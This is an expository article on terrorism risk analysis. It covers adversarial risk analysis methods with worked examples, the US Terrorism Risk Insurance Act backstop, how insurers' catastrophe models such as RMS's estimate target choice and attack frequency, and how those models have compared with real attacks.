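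In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and combined methods to the same problem, the screening of shipping containers for radiological material. They present a choice between treating terrorists' decisions as uncertainties for the defender and treating them as decisions by the attacker, but an analyst can do both.

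### Deriving attack probabilities from the attacker's problem

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) introduced adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender models the attacker's decision problem and derives probabilities for the attacker's choices, taking into account uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs. Banks and Anderson presented a forerunner in an appendix to the National Academies review of the bioterrorism assessment. They tabulated the costs of smallpox attacks under four possible defences, including stockpiling vaccine, and treated those costs as random quantities instead of fixed numbers.

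Game theory usually looks for an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side could improve on by changing its own plan alone. To calculate one, the analyst normally has to assume that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both sides assign the same probabilities to them. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) describes how a newer method, adversarial risk analysis, drops that assumption and solves only one side's decision problem. Defenders need to know their own preferences and have some opinion about the attacker's.

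When the attacker moves after the defender, the calculation has four steps.

1. Draw one possible attacker *k* at random: a set of payoffs *U*ₖ and a set of beliefs *P*ₖ about how likely each outcome is. The defender's uncertainty determines the distributions from which these come.
2. For each defence *d* and attack *a*, calculate the expected payoff to that attacker, Σₛ *U*ₖ(*d*, *a*, *s*) *P*ₖ(*s* | *d*, *a*), summing over the outcomes *s*. Record the attack with the highest payoff.
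3. Repeat for thousands of possible attackers. The probability of attack *a* under defence *d* is the share of draws in which *a* came out best.
4. For each defence, calculate the defender's expected utility with those attack probabilities and the defender's own estimates of the outcomes. Choose the defence with the highest.

The analyst uses the attacker's beliefs to predict what the attacker will choose, and the defender's beliefs to predict the result. For example, an attacker may choose route A because they believe it succeeds half the time, although a new lock has cut the chance to 5%.

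Suppose the defender thinks there's a 70% chance that the attacker will notice the strong lock. An attacker who notices it takes route B, for an expected loss of 30. One who doesn't tries route A, for an expected loss of 5. The overall expected loss is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 5 = 22.5. With the weaker locks, the expected loss is 25 whether or not the attacker notices them, because route A remains the attacker's best choice.

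| Assumption about the attacker | No new lock | Strong lock on A | Weaker locks on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares of 60%, 30% and 10% | 40 | 13 | 22 |
| Always picks the most damaging route | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| Notices a change with probability 0.7 | 50 | 22.5 | 25 |

The strong lock is therefore the better choice again, although it leaves a loss far above 13. If *q* is the chance that the attacker notices, the loss with the strong lock is 5 + 25*q*, which reaches 25 when *q* is 0.8. The defender only needs to know whether *q* is above or below 80%.

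A model can treat uncertainty about payoffs in the same way. Suppose there is also a 20% chance, independent of whether the attacker notices the lock, that the attacker lacks a skill needed for route B, and that the effort of acquiring it would offset 30 units of damage in the attacker's view. With the strong lock in place, attackers who notice it and have the skill choose route B (0.7 × 0.8 = 56%). Those who notice it but lack the skill choose route C (14%), which a worst-case model would ignore. The remaining 30% try route A. The expected loss is 0.56 × 30 + 0.14 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 19.7.

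An analyst could add not attacking as a fourth option, with a payoff of zero, and give every attack a cost. In the model, a defence that pushed the payoff of all three routes below zero would then deter the attacker. The figures above don't include deterrence because they all assume that an attack takes place.

With so few possibilities, we can work out the shares by hand. In a realistic problem, a computer estimates them by random sampling. With 10,000 draws, the sampling error on a 56% share is about half a percentage point. More draws will reduce that error, but they won't correct a mistaken belief about the attacker.

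The method also requires experts to describe the attacker only once, after which the attack probabilities for each new defence can be calculated. With the department's event tree, they would have had to revise those probabilities by hand for every defence. However, Banks and colleagues show that when the attacker sees the defence before choosing, adversarial risk analysis gives the same answer as a standard model, the Bayesian game, in which the attacker belongs to one of several hidden types. In that case, adversarial risk analysis adds a procedure for deciding what the types are and how likely each one is.

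### Attackers who don't maximize, and payoffs that are guesses

Real attackers may not calculate at all. Banks and colleagues accept this, and their own case against game theory relies on the many experiments in which people did not behave as it prescribes. In their approach, the modelled attacker can follow any rule the defender thinks plausible, and the defender can assign probabilities to several rules. Suppose a defender gives a 20% chance to an attacker who spreads attacks out of habit in the event tree's fixed shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and an 80% chance to the calculating attacker who notices the strong lock with probability 0.7. The expected loss is 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 22.5 = 20.6.

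If an attacker acts from habit, the defender can use past attacks to estimate which route the attacker will choose next. The defender gives each route a starting weight before seeing any data, adds one for each past attack by that route, and divides by the total for all routes. With starting weights of 1 and a record of four attacks by route A, one by B and none by C, the probabilities are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. Route C sensibly keeps some probability even though it has not been used. But those attacks took place under the old defences, so the record is useful only to the extent that the attacker acts from habit.

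The drawback of this flexibility is that an analyst can produce almost any set of attack probabilities by adjusting the attacker's payoffs, beliefs and decision rule. The analyst has to state these assumptions, so critics can dispute them one at a time, but the method doesn't provide evidence for any of them. If the defender's beliefs about the attacker are wrong, the probabilities will be wrong even when the calculation is correct.

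Analysts usually answer the objection that payoffs are guesses with sensitivity analysis. They vary each guess and look for the point at which the preferred defence changes, as with the 80% threshold for noticing the lock. If every plausible value leads to the same choice of defence, the guess doesn't matter much. If the threshold falls in the middle of the plausible range, the defender knows which fact is worth investigating. Banks and colleagues add, citing worked examples, that their solutions tend to be more robust than equilibria calculated from single estimates of the attacker's preferences. This is plausible because small errors matter less when the analyst averages over a range. But it holds only if the range reflects the real uncertainty, and the bioterrorism assessment showed how easily analysts can set a range by rule when experts have said too little.

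The method offers one modest safeguard even when the defender's guesses are poor. It will never select a defence that is worse than an available alternative against every attack, as long as the defender gives every attack a probability above zero.

### I think that they think that I think

An attacker who can see the defence doesn't have to guess what the defender has done, but if the defence is hidden, both sides have to guess, and each side's guess depends on the other's.

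Suppose the defender has one hidden guard, who cuts the attacker's success rate to 5% on the route they watch. An attacker who doesn't consider guards will use route A, so the defender should watch A. But if the attacker expects this, they will use route B, so the defender should watch B instead. If the attacker expects that too, they will go back to A, and the reasoning repeats without end.

Researchers usually end the regress by limiting the levels of reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent's strategy, a level-1 player assumes an opponent at level 0, and a level-2 player assumes one at level 1. Banks and colleagues cite empirical studies by Stahl and Wilson in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. This is the best evidence for limiting the levels, although a group that spends a year planning one attack may think further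 ahead than most people do in a game.

Each level also requires more guesses. To model an attacker at level 1, the defender needs distributions for the attacker's payoffs, beliefs about outcomes and beliefs about the defence. At level 2, the defender derives the last of these from three further distributions, making five in all. Banks and colleagues recommend stopping at the level where the defender runs out of information and using a deliberately vague distribution for whatever remains.

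The defender often doesn't need to resolve the regress. In the example, if the defender watches route A, the expected loss is 5 from an attack by A and 30 from an attack by B. If the defender watches route B, the expected loss is 50 from an attack by A and 5 from an attack by B. For an attack by route C, the expected loss is 10 in both cases. If the attack will come by A or B, watching A is better whenever the chance of A is above 25/70, or about 36%. A defender who gives equal weight to the three attackers described above, two of whom choose A, puts that chance at 67%. Further levels of reasoning would change the defender's choice only if they brought that chance below 36%.

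A defender can instead use game theory and post the guard at random, on route A 64% of the time and on route B otherwise. The expected loss then can't exceed 21.1, however the attacker reasons. A defender who trusts the 67% estimate expects to lose only 13.3 by always watching A, but will lose 30 if the attacker chooses B. Randomizing is therefore better for a defender who has no idea how the attacker thinks, but it gives one with good intelligence a larger expected loss than necessary.

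### Testing the models

Brown and colleagues say that officers and faculty at their school have done more than a hundred analyses of infrastructure around the world, which motivated and validated their approach. These analyses are good evidence that analysts can build and solve such models for real systems. They are weaker evidence about what attackers would do, since finding the most damaging way to disable a power grid doesn't show whether anyone would choose it.

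Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, explored using adversarial risk analysis to allocate resources against terrorism. Gil and Parra-Arnau (2019), in *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, carried out the full procedure for online monitoring, including a sensitivity analysis and a comparison with game theory. They used artificial data because real data were lacking, so their study shows that the calculation is feasible but does not test whether its predictions are accurate.

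A proper test would use the model to predict how attacks will be distributed after a change in defences, then make the change and count the attacks. Bioterrorist attacks are far too rare for this. Computer security is more promising, and *Insider threat modeling* (2019) lists both cybersecurity and adversarial classification among the method's uses. In adversarial classification, a machine-learning system sorts incoming items, such as spam and legitimate email, while some senders alter their messages to get past it. Training a filter only on old messages means assuming that senders won't adapt, just as using an event tree with fixed attack shares means assuming that attackers won't.

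The general procedure in Banks and colleagues' overview suits this problem. The defender describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, simulates the attacks such an opponent would make, and chooses the defence that performs best against them. Spammers can easily test a filter as often as they like, so the chance that they notice a change is probably close to 1. A chance that high would favour the two weaker locks over the strong one in the three-route example. The operator of a busy filter sees thousands of attempts a day and can compare the predicted shares with the observed ones after every update.

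## How do insurers' terrorism models work?

Insurers suddenly had to start modelling terrorists' choices after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until then, standard commercial policies in the United States had covered terrorism (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Many did so only because their wording did not exclude it, which insurers call silent coverage, and customers paid almost nothing extra for it.

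The attacks cost insurers more than $40 billion, mostly for losses on a site of about 16 acres, according to *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, a 2013 white paper from the catastrophe modelling company Risk Management Solutions (RMS). Insurers and reinsurers, the companies that insure them, then abandoned the terrorism market, according to an American Bankers Association letter to Congress described in ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The withdrawal soon affected lenders. The rating agency Fitch downgraded more than $4 billion of commercial mortgage securities because terrorism insurance was unavailable.

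### The government backstop

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. It requires commercial property and casualty insurers to offer terrorism cover, though customers can decline it. The Act also provides a government backstop, a commitment by the Treasury to pay part of the losses from a large attack, above what private insurers bear.

The Treasury shares insurers' losses only if its secretary certifies the event as an act of terrorism and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business. The Treasury pays 80% of losses above the deductible and the insurer pays 20%, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and a $700 million loss would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, or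 $300 million in all. The Treasury would pay the other $400 million.

Earlier terms were more generous. RMS lists a federal share of 85% and a trigger of $100 million under the 2007 version of the act. Even then, the head of the insurer ACE said his company would stop offering terrorism cover if the act lapsed, because the money it made from this cover was "a rounding error".

The government has never had to pay a claim. Congress has renewed the programme four times, and it now expires on 31 December 2027. The House passed a seven-year extension on 29 June 2026 by 373 votes to 15, and the Senate passed its own by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The bills differ on key thresholds, so the chambers must compromise or adopt one version (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate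 differences await resolution*). The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million from 2029, but Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, finds its structure largely the same as in 2019.

Senators have also offered their bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to APPA, a trade association for public power utilities. Congress returned on 30 November with three working weeks left in the year. Any bill that doesn't reach the president in that time has to start again in the new Congress (Connecticut Public, *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress*, 2026). Senators would still have most of 2027 to try again.

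### Targets, weapons and footprints

The act required insurers to offer terrorism cover, but they had to estimate for themselves how much risk they were taking. Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which Moody's bought in 2021, released a model in September 2002 to help them do this.

The modellers began with a list of about 1,500 targets, Insurance Journal reported at the launch, including named landmarks and the business districts of large cities. They paired these with 16 types of attack, from conventional explosives to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By 2013 the list had grown to 9,800 targets around the world and 35 types of attack. The model simulated just over 90,000 attacks, leaving out most of the 343,000 possible combinations of target and type.

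Each simulated attack has a damage footprint, a map of how severe its effects are at each place around the target. For a bomb, engineers calculate how the blast pressure weakens with distance and how much damage it does to each kind of building. For a contaminant, they calculate how far it spreads and which streets the authorities would close. The model then adds up property damage, lost business and casualties.

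This part is much like a hurricane model, except that an attack damages a far smaller area. Placing an insured building one block from its true address makes little difference to a hurricane loss estimate, but it can change the estimated damage from a bomb from broken windows to total destruction.

### Which target would they choose?

Gordon Woo, the mathematician who designed the model, assumed that attackers favour the weapons and targets with the lowest technical, logistical and security barriers. They also want a spectacular result, so the modeller has to balance a target's attractiveness against its defences. Woo's *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* describes how to do this in four steps.

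1. Terrorism experts sort cities into tiers, and types of target into classes, by how attractive they are to the group. They consider symbolic value, name recognition in the Middle East, and the likely deaths and economic loss.
2. The modeller converts the ranks into numbers by assuming that each step down the list divides attractiveness *U* by a constant factor. In symbols, log *U* = *k*₀ − *k*₁*C* − *k*₂*T*, where *C* is the city's tier and *T* the target's class.
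3. Attractive targets already have the most protection, so an extra unit of defence achieves less there. Woo assumes that the resulting fall in the attacker's chance of success is proportional to *U*^(−λ).
4. The attacker chooses targets at random, with probabilities *P* that leave the defender nothing to gain by moving guards from one target to another. The benefit of an extra unit of defence is proportional to *P* × *U* × *U*^(−λ), so this product must be equal everywhere, which makes *P* proportional to *U*^(λ−1).

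Suppose there are four tiers with one target each, every tier is a quarter as attractive as the one above, and λ is 1.5.

| City tier | Attractiveness | Probability proportional to attractiveness | Probability from Woo's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 53% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 19% | 27% |
| 3 | 1/16 | 5% | 13% |
| 4 | 1/64 | 1% | 7% |

Woo says that game theory moves probability away from the most attractive targets because they are likely to be well defended. That is true in this example only because λ is below 2. If λ were 3, the top tier would receive 94% of the probability, and if λ were below 1, the least attractive target would be the most likely.

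In practice the modeller doesn't have to know λ. Combining the steps gives log *P* = *a* − *b*₁*C* − *b*₂*T*, where the slopes *b*₁ and *b*₂ determine how steeply the probability falls as *C* and *T* rise. Woo proposes estimating the slopes from past attacks, with expert judgement where there are too few. The formula's shape comes from game theory, though it rests partly on an analogy with Fechner's law, a rule from psychology about how people perceive stimuli such as light. Woo cites the law to justify the constant factor in the second step, but it isn't evidence about terrorists.

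The evidence for the slopes comes mostly from other countries. *Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market* (Ulrich, 2006), testimony to Congress for RMS, described a catalogue of more than 24,000 terrorist events, including 1,000 car bombs or worse since September 2001. About 45% of the large jihadist attacks took place in a country's political or economic capital, and two thirds in one of its five main cities. Applied to the United States, this pattern concentrates the risk in a few cities. By 2013, New York accounted for 41% of the country's average annual terrorism loss in the model, and Chicago, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington together accounted for another 35%.

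The concentration of terrorism risk makes it hard to insure, because insurers can't offset their exposure in Manhattan with policies in small towns that hardly anyone would attack. The estimated concentration depends on the assumption that foreign groups would treat American cities as they treat their own capitals, which is plausible for al-Qaeda but less so for a domestic group with a local grievance.

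### Large plots are easier to catch

Woo's other main assumption is that the more people take part in a plot, the more likely the authorities are to discover it. Participants have relatives and acquaintances who may notice something, and surveillance may pick up any message they send.

If each participant independently has a probability *p* of exposing the plot, a plot with *n* participants survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so larger plots are less likely to survive. This is an illustration, not RMS's formula. RMS says only that in its model, the chance of interdiction (the authorities stopping the plot) depends on the number of operatives.

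| Participants | Chance of survival if *p* is 0.2 | Chance of survival if *p* is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| 19 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

At *p* = 0.2, a ten-person plot would have to do about seven and a half times as much damage if it succeeded as a one-person plot to match its expected damage. Complicated weapons need more people, so the assumption makes the worst attacks in the catalogue much less likely. RMS cites Osama bin Laden's instruction that plots against the United States should involve no more than ten operatives as evidence that terrorists see the same trade-off.

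The effect depends heavily on *p*, as the last row shows. Nineteen men hijacked the aircraft in 2001. A plot of that size would almost certainly have failed at *p* = 0.2, but would have had better than a one-in-three chance of success at 0.05. The assumption therefore depends on the quality of surveillance, and a model calibrated when surveillance is strong will understate the danger if surveillance weakens.

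Participants in a plot aren't independent either. RMS points out that the two bombers of the 2013 Boston Marathon were brothers, so only one family could have given them away. A group can also limit what each member knows. Woo notes that the 2001 hijackers had few links with one another, which made them less efficient but harder to detect. The number of participants gives a rough idea of the risk of exposure, but the number of people who could betray the whole plot would be a better measure.

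### How often, and how many at once

The probabilities so far describe how likely each attack is, assuming one happens. To estimate an annual loss, the modeller also needs to know how often attacks happen. RMS estimates how many attacks terrorists are likely to attempt in a year and what share the authorities will stop. It counted about 30 major plots in the United States that led to convictions in the decade after the 2001 attacks. The authorities failed to stop three major plotters in that decade, two on aircraft and one in Times Square, but all three bombs malfunctioned.

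If those three are among the 30, one plot in ten got past the authorities, a rate of 0.3 a year. RMS describes the annual frequency of attacks as "quite narrowly bounded" by intelligence and police work. But three events in ten years are statistically compatible with any rate from about 0.06 to 0.9 a year, even if the threat and the defences stayed the same throughout.

Ulrich argued that the frequency of successful attacks is less uncertain than the frequency of hurricanes reaching the coast, because fifty tropical storms could form in one season but nobody could plan fifty major attacks without someone being arrested. He is right about the number of attacks in a single year, which will nearly always be zero or one, but premiums depend on the long-run rate. Rates of 0.1 and 0.3 attacks a year both produce mostly years without an attack, but the higher rate implies three times the average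 annual loss.

A successful attack also changes the rate of later attacks, because governments tighten security afterwards and terrorists may prefer to wait. The usual assumption that events are independent therefore doesn't hold. Woo illustrates this with two states, relaxed and strict security, and supposes that major attacks succeed only in the relaxed state. If these attacks occur at rate *u* while security is relaxed, and strict security lapses at rate *v*, their long-run frequency is *uv*/(*u* + *v*).

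For example, suppose an attack takes two years on average to succeed once security is relaxed, and strict security lasts four years. A successful attack then happens every six years on average. Keeping security strict for eight years would increase the average interval to ten years.

Security has no time to tighten between attacks on the same day. RMS included simultaneous strikes in its catalogue from the start because al-Qaeda was known for them. Such strikes raise the loss from a single event, but including them doesn't imply that a second wave will follow.

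The threat can change faster than an insurer can change its policies, so RMS also supplies alternative outlooks, each with different assumptions about how the threat might develop. An outlook with twice as many attempts doubles the average annual loss on every building, if nothing else changes. One that makes unconventional weapons more likely mainly raises the exceedance curve for the largest losses. Users can check whether a decision still makes sense under each outlook, but they can't tell from the outlooks which one is right.

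### The rival models

AIR Worldwide, now part of Verisk, and EQECAT sold competing models that relied more on panels of experts. AIR used the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Its panel estimated the frequency of attacks and the likely targets and weapons, and the modellers combined these estimates with damage calculations much like those of RMS.

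An expert panel can consider factors that no formula includes, such as a terrorist group's quarrels or its need for publicity. But modellers have to consult the experts again after a major change in security. The same is true of the US government's event tree for bioterrorism.

The RMS model differs less from AIR's than the vendors' descriptions suggest. RMS also consulted experts, including specialists from the University of St Andrews, the defence publisher Jane's and RAND, and formally elicited judgements from senior US officials. Its experts ranked targets, while AIR's estimated probabilities more directly. If all the vendors consulted people with similar backgrounds, agreement between their models would be weak evidence that any of them was right.

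### Where the data run out

Ulrich acknowledged that where facts were scarce, RMS had to use "supposition", informed by expert opinion and other open sources.

| Input | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Building values and numbers of employees | Insurers' records |
| Damage from a conventional bomb | Engineering calculations |
| Relative likelihood of different bomb sizes | Attacks and attempts in countries with similar security |
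| Preference for large cities | Attacks in other countries, expert rankings |
| Attempts per year and share stopped | Published plots and convictions, trends, expert opinion |
| Intent and ability to use unconventional weapons | Expert opinion, a survey of jihadist websites |

The inputs become less reliable further down the table, and the largest possible losses depend on the last row. In 2013 RMS simulated 47,000 attacks on the United States with unconventional weapons, more than half its catalogue. A few would have cost insurers nearly as much as the industry's surplus, then about $600 billion. Insurers almost always excluded such attacks from terrorism policies.

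RMS had no access to classified information and didn't want it in the model, because insurers would then have needed staff with security clearances to use the results. Ulrich instead asked the government to declassify totals, such as the number of plots it had stopped without an arrest or a public announcement. Those figures would have improved the estimate of attempts, which leaves out every plot that never became public.

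### Limits, prices and reinsurance

More than 100 insurers, reinsurers and brokers were using the RMS model by 2006. Ulrich advised them not to depend on its probabilities alone and described three ways to control the risk.

The simplest is a concentration limit. An insurer might allow itself no more than $500 million of exposure within any circle of 400 metres' radius, counting property and workers' compensation together. It might also require that a two-ton truck bomb anywhere in the country cost it no more than $100 million. (The Treasury sets insurers a similar exercise each year.)

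An insurer can meet the first limit and still exceed the second. Suppose it has $480 million of exposure around a landmark, which is within the first limit. A bomb destroys 80% of the nearest $100 million, 20% of the next $150 million and 2% of the remaining $230 million. The loss is $114.6 million, which exceeds the second limit, so the insurer has to give up some business close to the landmark or buy more reinsurance. Both limits depend on the first two rows of the table, where the data are best, and don't require an estimate of how often terrorists will attack.

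Insurers need an estimate of attack frequency to set prices, and those prices have to include a large margin for uncertainty. RMS reported that the standard deviation of annual terrorism losses in its model was almost six times the average. A loss of fixed size that happened about once in 37 years would be equally variable. State regulation also restricted what insurers could charge and how far they could control their exposure, according to Ulrich, so an insurer with a good estimate couldn't always act on it.

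An insurer uses both kinds of result when it buys reinsurance. The loss from the truck bomb suggests how much cover it needs to survive such an attack. The exceedance curve shows how often losses would be large enough for the reinsurer to pay, which helps the insurer judge whether the price is fair.

RMS found that terrorism losses at return periods of 100 to 500 years could be comparable with those from severe winter storms and tornadoes, and at longer return periods with those from hurricanes and earthquakes. But it assumed that terrorists strike when buildings are fullest and that natural disasters happen at random times of day, which raises the injury claims from terrorism. The assumption may well be realistic, since an attacker can choose the hour. RMS published the comparison while arguing for renewing the federal backstop, which its insurance clients supported.

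## How have terrorism models compared with real attacks?

A terrorism model predicts how much damage a given attack would do, which targets and weapons attackers will choose, and how often attacks will happen and how much they will cost. Each prediction needs its own test, because a model can calculate the effects of a bomb correctly and still be wrong about how many bombings there will be. Most published assessments come from RMS, which is assessing a model it sells.

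### Damage from a known attack

Woo (2005), in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, called estimating the damage from a known weapon at a known target "an objective technical problem". Modellers can check blast software against experiments and past bombings. His example is a car bomb that exploded about 25 metres short of the entrance to the Marriott Hotel in Jakarta in August 2003. Blast modelling suggested that the damage would probably have cost one and a half times as much if the bomb had exploded at the entrance. Since no bomb exploded there, the example illustrates a use of the software but doesn't test its accuracy.

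A proper test for insurers would compare the modelled loss with the claims they paid, but those claims are hard to establish even for the largest attack on record. RMS put the insured loss from the World Trade Center attacks at about $32.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *RMS* (2006). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, gave nearly $36 billion for the 2001 attacks in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risks*, and by 2013 RMS was using a figure above $40 billion. Some of the difference may come from inflation and from the kinds of insurance each estimate counts.

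Even a model that calculated the blast perfectly would understate what insurers pay if it left out some types of loss. The losses that RMS published in 2013 covered buildings, contents, business interruption and workers' compensation, but not liability claims or the rise in building costs after a disaster. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) cites an estimate that liability claims made up 12% of the losses from the 2001 attacks.

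Models from different firms give losses of a similar size for a bombing in a big city. AIR estimated almost $12 billion for a delivery truck bomb, according to Insurance Journal's *White Paper Analyzes Loss Retention Under Terrorism Extension Act* (2005). Woo (2013), in *Testimony on Terrorism Insurance Risk Modeling*, estimated about $10 billion for a foiled 2004 plot against buildings in New York and Washington. These were different attacks and neither happened, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the models are accurate.

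### Choice of targets and weapons

On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers attacked London's transport system, killing 52 other people. RMS later described the attack as an opportunity to validate its model, which assumes that terrorists follow the path of least resistance. The bombers chose trains and a bus with minimal security over well-defended government buildings. They also used backpack bombs, which take far less money and effort than vehicle bombs. RMS's account doesn't compare a predicted loss or attack rate with the real one, so at most it supports the model's assumption about how terrorists choose targets and weapons.

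Woo had already offered a better example, in which there is evidence that the attackers considered the harder target. In November 2003, terrorists bombed the British consulate in Istanbul after also scouting the American embassy, which had moved to a stronghold.

The principle can explain almost any target after the event. It can explain an attack on commuters by weak security and an attack on a landmark by the publicity it brings. After a lone bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester in 2017, RMS described the time and place as optimal for his attack. A stricter test would be to publish a ranked list of targets in advance and then record where each attack fell on the list.

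RMS made one prediction in 2002 that could have proved wrong. It expected attacks to concentrate in a few famous cities, while a rival "heartland theory" held that terrorists might strike small towns so that no American could feel safe. Of the five later bomb plots that Woo lists, three targeted cities in the model's top five (New York, Washington and Chicago), and the other two targeted Dallas and Portland. However, he included only plots against major commercial sites, which are mostly in large cities, so the list could hardly have supported the heartland theory. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing also took place outside the top five cities, though one of the bombers told the FBI that they had meant to go on to Times Square.

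The models did less well at anticipating weapons. The smallest conventional attack in the 2013 catalogue was a 600-pound car bomb, and the standard disaster scenario for insurers was a truck bomb in a business district. RMS wrote in about 2020 that no terrorist vehicle bomb had succeeded in Britain or the United States since 2001. Terrorists instead used backpack bombs, guns and knives, which kill people but seldom cause the large property losses that the model was built to estimate. RMS had noticed the trend by September 2005, when its director of terrorism research said that terrorists were turning to smaller attacks on soft targets.

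### Forecasts of frequency and loss

The same month, RMS announced that the risk of extreme terrorist events over the next five years had increased, while better security had slightly reduced the risk of an attack on American soil. No extreme attack on the United States followed in those five years. But Insurance Journal's *RMS Model Shows Increased Risk of Extreme U.S. Terrorism Losses* (2005) reports no probabilities, so nobody can score the forecast. If the five-year risk had doubled from 1% to 2%, there would still have been a 98% chance of no extreme attack.

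RMS made a more specific prediction in an analysis for the CBO. If an attack occurred, the insured loss had less than a 10% chance of exceeding about $30 billion, Insurance Journal reported. Testing that prediction would require data on the losses from dozens of successful attacks.

In a 2013 paper, RMS wrote that successful large-scale attacks might happen only "once a generation, or less". If a generation is 25 years, the rate is at most about 4% a year, and the chance of no such attack in the twelve years from 2014 to 2025 was at least 61%. The paper divides the average annual loss between cities but gives no total in dollars, so readers can't compare that loss with claims.

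A year later the company lowered its estimated frequency of large attacks in Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom. RMS's *Managing the Changing Landscape of Terrorism Risk* (2014) explained that a decade of data showed a steady and significant fall in such attacks. Revising the model to fit the evidence was good practice, but it also means the company had come to consider its earlier frequencies for those countries too high for current use.

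The CBO's forecasts are easier to check because they are in dollars. It expected the 2005 extension of the federal backstop to cost $1.5 billion over ten years, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Feds See TRIA 10-Year Cost As $1.5 Billion* (2006). It expected the seven-year extension of 2007 to lead to about $7.7 billion of federal spending, according to CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*. CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk in 2015 and Beyond* projected another $3.1 billion over ten years. These forecasts total $12.3 billion for cover from 2006 to 2020, but the government paid nothing.

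These were averages over many possible outcomes, and the CBO allowed for a substantial chance of no loss in any given year. If the whole $12.3 billion came from rare attacks costing the government $20 billion each, the forecast implied 0.6 attacks in fifteen years and a 54% chance of none. If it came from attacks costing $3 billion each, the forecast implied about four attacks and a less than 2% chance of none. The record is therefore evidence against frequent, moderate payouts, but it provides almost no evidence about rare, enormous ones.

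The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) reports that the Treasury has never certified an attack under the act. Insurers have paid claims since 2002 for attacks that the Treasury didn't certify, such as the Boston bombing, but these losses have been far smaller than those from the 2001 attacks.

The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers, excluding those owned by their own customers, earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025. The 2001 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, so a single repeat would have used up nearly all of those premiums if insurers had borne the whole loss. If such attacks happen once in 23 years on average, there is still a 37% chance of 23 years without one, so the lack of a repeat doesn't show that insurers overcharged.

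### What twenty quiet years prove

Suppose a model gives a 1% chance each year of a very large loss, and the years are independent. The chance of twenty years without such a loss is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the annual chance is 5%, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis only if it gives a probability below 5% to results at least as extreme as those observed, so they wouldn't reject either rate after twenty years without such a loss.

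| Annual chance of a very large loss | Chance of 20 years without one | Quiet years needed to reject the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 15% | 4% | 19 |

Only rates above about 14% a year fail the test. Ruling those out is still useful, because many people in late 2001 expected further attacks on that scale within months. But an insurer's average annual loss is five times higher at a rate of 5% than at 1%, and the quiet period barely helps to distinguish those two rates. If they seemed equally likely at the start, twenty quiet years would raise the probability of the lower one only to about 70%.

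Starting the count just after an attack also makes low estimates look more accurate than they are. Counting from 2001 to 2025 gives one very large loss in 25 years, which is statistically compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 22% a year. That range assumes a constant rate, but security and the terrorist threat both changed over the period. The record therefore reflects an average of past conditions, and next year's may differ.

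### Foiled plots as extra data

RMS also counts plots that the authorities stopped, to get more evidence than a handful of attacks can provide. Woo told Congress how the likelihood of the authorities stopping a plot varied with the number of people involved.

| Plotters | Chance that the authorities stop the plot | Chance that it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 74% |
| 2 | 46% | 54% |
| 4 | 70% | 30% |
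| 8 | 91% | 9% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% |

If each plotter has a 26% chance of giving the plot away, the formula for independent plotters described earlier matches all ten entries in Woo's full table to within about a percentage point. The table therefore rests on one estimated number rather than ten separate observations. Osama bin Laden's ten-operative limit, which Woo again cites in support, can't show whether a ten-person plot has a 5% or 25% chance of getting through.

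The 2004 plot shows why such data help. Police arrested Dhiren Barot and seven accomplices, who had planned to attack buildings in New York and Washington. An insurer's claims record doesn't include the plot, but a modeller can treat it as a $10 billion loss that had a 9% chance of happening, and add $0.9 billion to the expected losses for that period. The plot also shows what kind of attack a capable group was planning. But the $0.9 billion figure depends on the assumed chance of discovery. If each plotter had only a 10% chance of exposing the plot, a group of eight would avoid discovery 43% of the time, and the same plot would add $4.3 billion.

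Accounting for failed bombs requires a similar judgment. Three bombs malfunctioned in the United States in the decade after 2001. If each had a 50% chance of working, the expected number of successful attacks for the decade is 1.5. It is 0.6 if the chance was 20%, and 2.4 if it was 80%.

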